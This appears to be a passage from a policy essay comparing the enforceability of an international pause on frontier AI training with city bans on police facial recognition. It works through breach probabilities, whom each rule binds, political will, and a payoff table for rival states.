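Barnett gives a reason to accept the second premise. If a developer trains a dangerous model during a pause and the authority finds out, the developer can delete the model but cannot prove that no copy remains. The parameters of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on one small drive, and developers routinely save many copies during training. Training such a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so the authority would then have to watch every small group of chips that could run the model. That is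 far harder than watching large data centres.

The 40% figure assumes that breaches are independent, which they may not be. If all ten parties exploited the same flaw in the monitoring, so that either all of them cheated or none did, the chance of any breach would be only 5%, but the authority would face ten breaches at once. If no two parties ever cheated during the same pause, the chance would be 50%. The true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

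A breach that comes late also leaves the pause with something to show for itself. Suppose that the pause was due to last ten years and that the risk of a first breach was constant throughout. The total risk is −10 × ln 0.95, or 0.513, and the average time before a breach or the planned end would be:

10 × 0.401 ÷ 0.513 ≈ 7.8 years

So a pause with a 40% chance of failure would still last 78% of the planned time on average. Carlsmith thinks the first few years would be the most valuable for research on making AI safe, so losing the later years would matter less. But in Gan's model, the later a breach happens, the less time the other side has to respond.

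The premise that harm is proportional to the number of face searches is also a problem, because it describes the total harm in a city and doesn't account for how much each victim suffers. In 2023, Detroit's police arrested Porcha Woodruff for robbery and carjacking after a false match. She was eight months pregnant, and they held her in a cell for 11 hours. Hers was one of 100 searches that year, and the other 99 did not lead to a wrongful arrest. Even if a ban had stopped 95 of those 99, she would have suffered just as much.

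Total harm may not fall in proportion to the number of searches. Detroit ran nine searches in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2023. At a rate of one wrongful arrest per 100 searches, nine searches carry about a 9% chance of another wrongful arrest. But all nine searches concerned Black men, and many face recognition programs misidentify people with darker skin more often, although the best ones show little difference. If the remaining searches are riskier than those that stopped, the harm has fallen by less than 91%. It may have fallen by more if the police now check each match carefully.

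The harm from facial recognition depends heavily on what officers do with a match. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, blames wrongful arrests in the Florida city on police who treated a list of candidates as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, rather than as a reason to investigate. A few careless searches could do more damage than many careful ones. The borrowed searches that continue after a ban might well be among the worse ones, since they leave fewer records for a defence lawyer to challenge.

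The harm from facial recognition searches can also continue after the searches stop. *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers* (Blake, 2026) reports that cases involving the Milwaukee police's past use of the technology are still in the criminal justice system.

These objections make "about 95%" too neat, but the two bans still differ in how much failure they can tolerate. A city can release and compensate someone it has wrongly arrested, and her arrest does not lead to everyone else's. A dangerous model might harm people everywhere, and nobody could reliably withdraw it. This argument assumes that such a model is possible. If a breach of the pause would produce only a slightly better chatbot, a pause could tolerate failure about as well as a use ban.

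### Changing whom the rule binds

Two imaginary cases help to separate what a rule forbids from whom it binds.

In the first case, a state trains frontier models in its defence ministry's two data centres, and its president halts only that project. The government can stop the funding, close the engineers' accounts and cut the power, much as American agencies removed Claude within days of Trump's order. To carry on in secret, an engineer would need thousands of chips for weeks, and could not get them just by asking a friend. This pause looks at least as easy to enforce as a ban on police face searches.

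Carlsmith makes the same point about restraint by a single developer or state. This needs no agreement, because a cautious actor "can just do it". He and Barnett both note that its rivals may carry on, so the halt would be easy to enforce but might achieve little.

In the second case, a city must stop every private shop from scanning faces. Suppose it has 10,000 shops and 98% of them obey. If the other 200 each scan 500 customers a day, they scan 100,000 faces a day, nearly four times as many as New York's police searched for in all of 2025. The city doesn't control what the shops buy, so, like Portland and Erie County, it would depend on someone outside the business to notice a violation.

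The forbidden act stayed the same in each case, and only the party changed. A pause became much easier once the government had only itself to stop, and a ban on face recognition became much harder once it applied to shops. The same pattern appears if foreign states are included:

| | The government itself | Private parties at home | A foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Face recognition** | Orders, purchasing rules and audits stop most use | Thousands of shops, and little evidence visible from outside | Outsiders can criticise or sanction, but cannot give orders |
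| **Frontier training** | The government can cut the power | A few large companies, with data centres that inspectors can visit | The state has to consent or give in to pressure |

Moscow's police are an example of the upper right cell, because they still use face recognition even though the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia. The technology was the same as in San Francisco, but the court had no power over the officers.

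Even when two rules bind the same kind of party, what they forbid affects how hard they are to enforce. For private parties within a country, a pause would probably be easier to enforce than a ban on face scans, because there are few frontier developers and many shops, and developers need far more equipment than shops do. Carlsmith thinks the problem would be "significantly easier" if a committed government had to restrain only the computing and research within its own borders. He notes that governments already forbid some kinds of biological and chemical weapons research.

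People who work on the same technology can also have different motives. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, which helped keep research on new DNA technologies from advancing faster than knowledge of the risks. It argues that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may. The leading AI companies have billions of dollars at stake, so their government would have to watch them more closely than a university laboratory using the same chips.

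In AP's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Amodei ranks possible agreements between the same rival states by how likely governments are to sign them. He considers a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible, and expects a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself to be harder to agree on. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that uses are easier to restrict than training. Governments would give up very little by signing a ban on making biological weapons with AI, but that ban might be harder to enforce than a limit on training, because a secret weapons team needs only a few chips to run a model.

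How hard a ban is to enforce depends more on whom it binds than on the technology it covers. The technology mainly determines what evidence a breach leaves. Breaching a pause on frontier training would leave good evidence, and the main problem with enforcing a pause is that it has to bind states, which have no authority above them.

### Whether political will decides both

A sceptic might say that these arguments matter less than whether governments want their rules to work. Carlsmith calls political will the "first and most central bottleneck" for serious efforts to restrain AI development. The claim that political will determines whether both bans succeed goes beyond his, but some evidence supports it. Milwaukee's police stopped their facial recognition searches a day after commissioners publicly objected, while San Francisco's police disciplined nobody over theirs.

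The same goes for a pause. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported in September that Trump had rejected a slowdown because China would catch up, and that Beijing had called the companies' warnings "fearmongering". John Strand, who owns a computer security firm, told TechRadar he did not see how restrictions could work unless states and the major AI companies moved in the same direction. The Berkeley professors think states would keep to a pause if they expected to lose the benefits of later cooperation by breaking it, but the professors admit that policymakers in both countries may lack the patience.

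The claim that a ban succeeds when a government has the will to enforce it is true by definition if success is the only evidence of will. Testing it requires separate evidence, such as the money the government spent or the votes it risked. Austin is a difficult case for the claim. Its council had passed an unusually strict resolution, but police officers were able to break it for months because the council did not know. More determined councillors might have paid for an audit of police emails, but it would have missed requests made by phone.

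Barnett expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers will also act against violators. In Gan's model, the same worry can weaken enforcement by making a threat to resume the race hard to believe.

Two governments can also fail to get a pause they both want. Under Gan's scores, a country gains by cheating even when its rival complies. Carlsmith thinks the danger may be great enough to remove that temptation. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if one's own country builds superintelligence, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose that a country values survival at 1 if it leads the world afterwards, 0.5 if its rival leads, and 0.75 if neither rushed, and that each is equally likely to finish first if both rush.

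| | The rival holds back | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **The country holds back** | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| **The country rushes** | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | (0.5 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.35 |

Each country would rather hold back if the other does. But if q is the chance that the rival holds back, doing the same is better only when:

0.675q + 0.2(1 − q) > 0.5q + 0.35(1 − q), so q > 0.15 ÷ 0.325 ≈ 46%

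Both governments would prefer a pause to a race, but both will race if each thinks the other is less than 46% likely to pause. That figure comes from invented values, but any similar set has such a threshold. Inspections could raise a government's confidence above it, but neither government would learn what the other is doing merely by wanting a pause more.

How well a ban can be enforced also depends on when the political will appears. Barnett classes a state's refusal to accept inspections as reversible, because leaders can change their minds. He considers it almost impossible to undo the discovery of a more efficient training method or the creation of a dangerous model. A city council that starts to care about its face recognition ban five years late can still prevent future searches, but a government that decides on a pause after someone has trained a dangerous model may no longer be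 able to control the copies.
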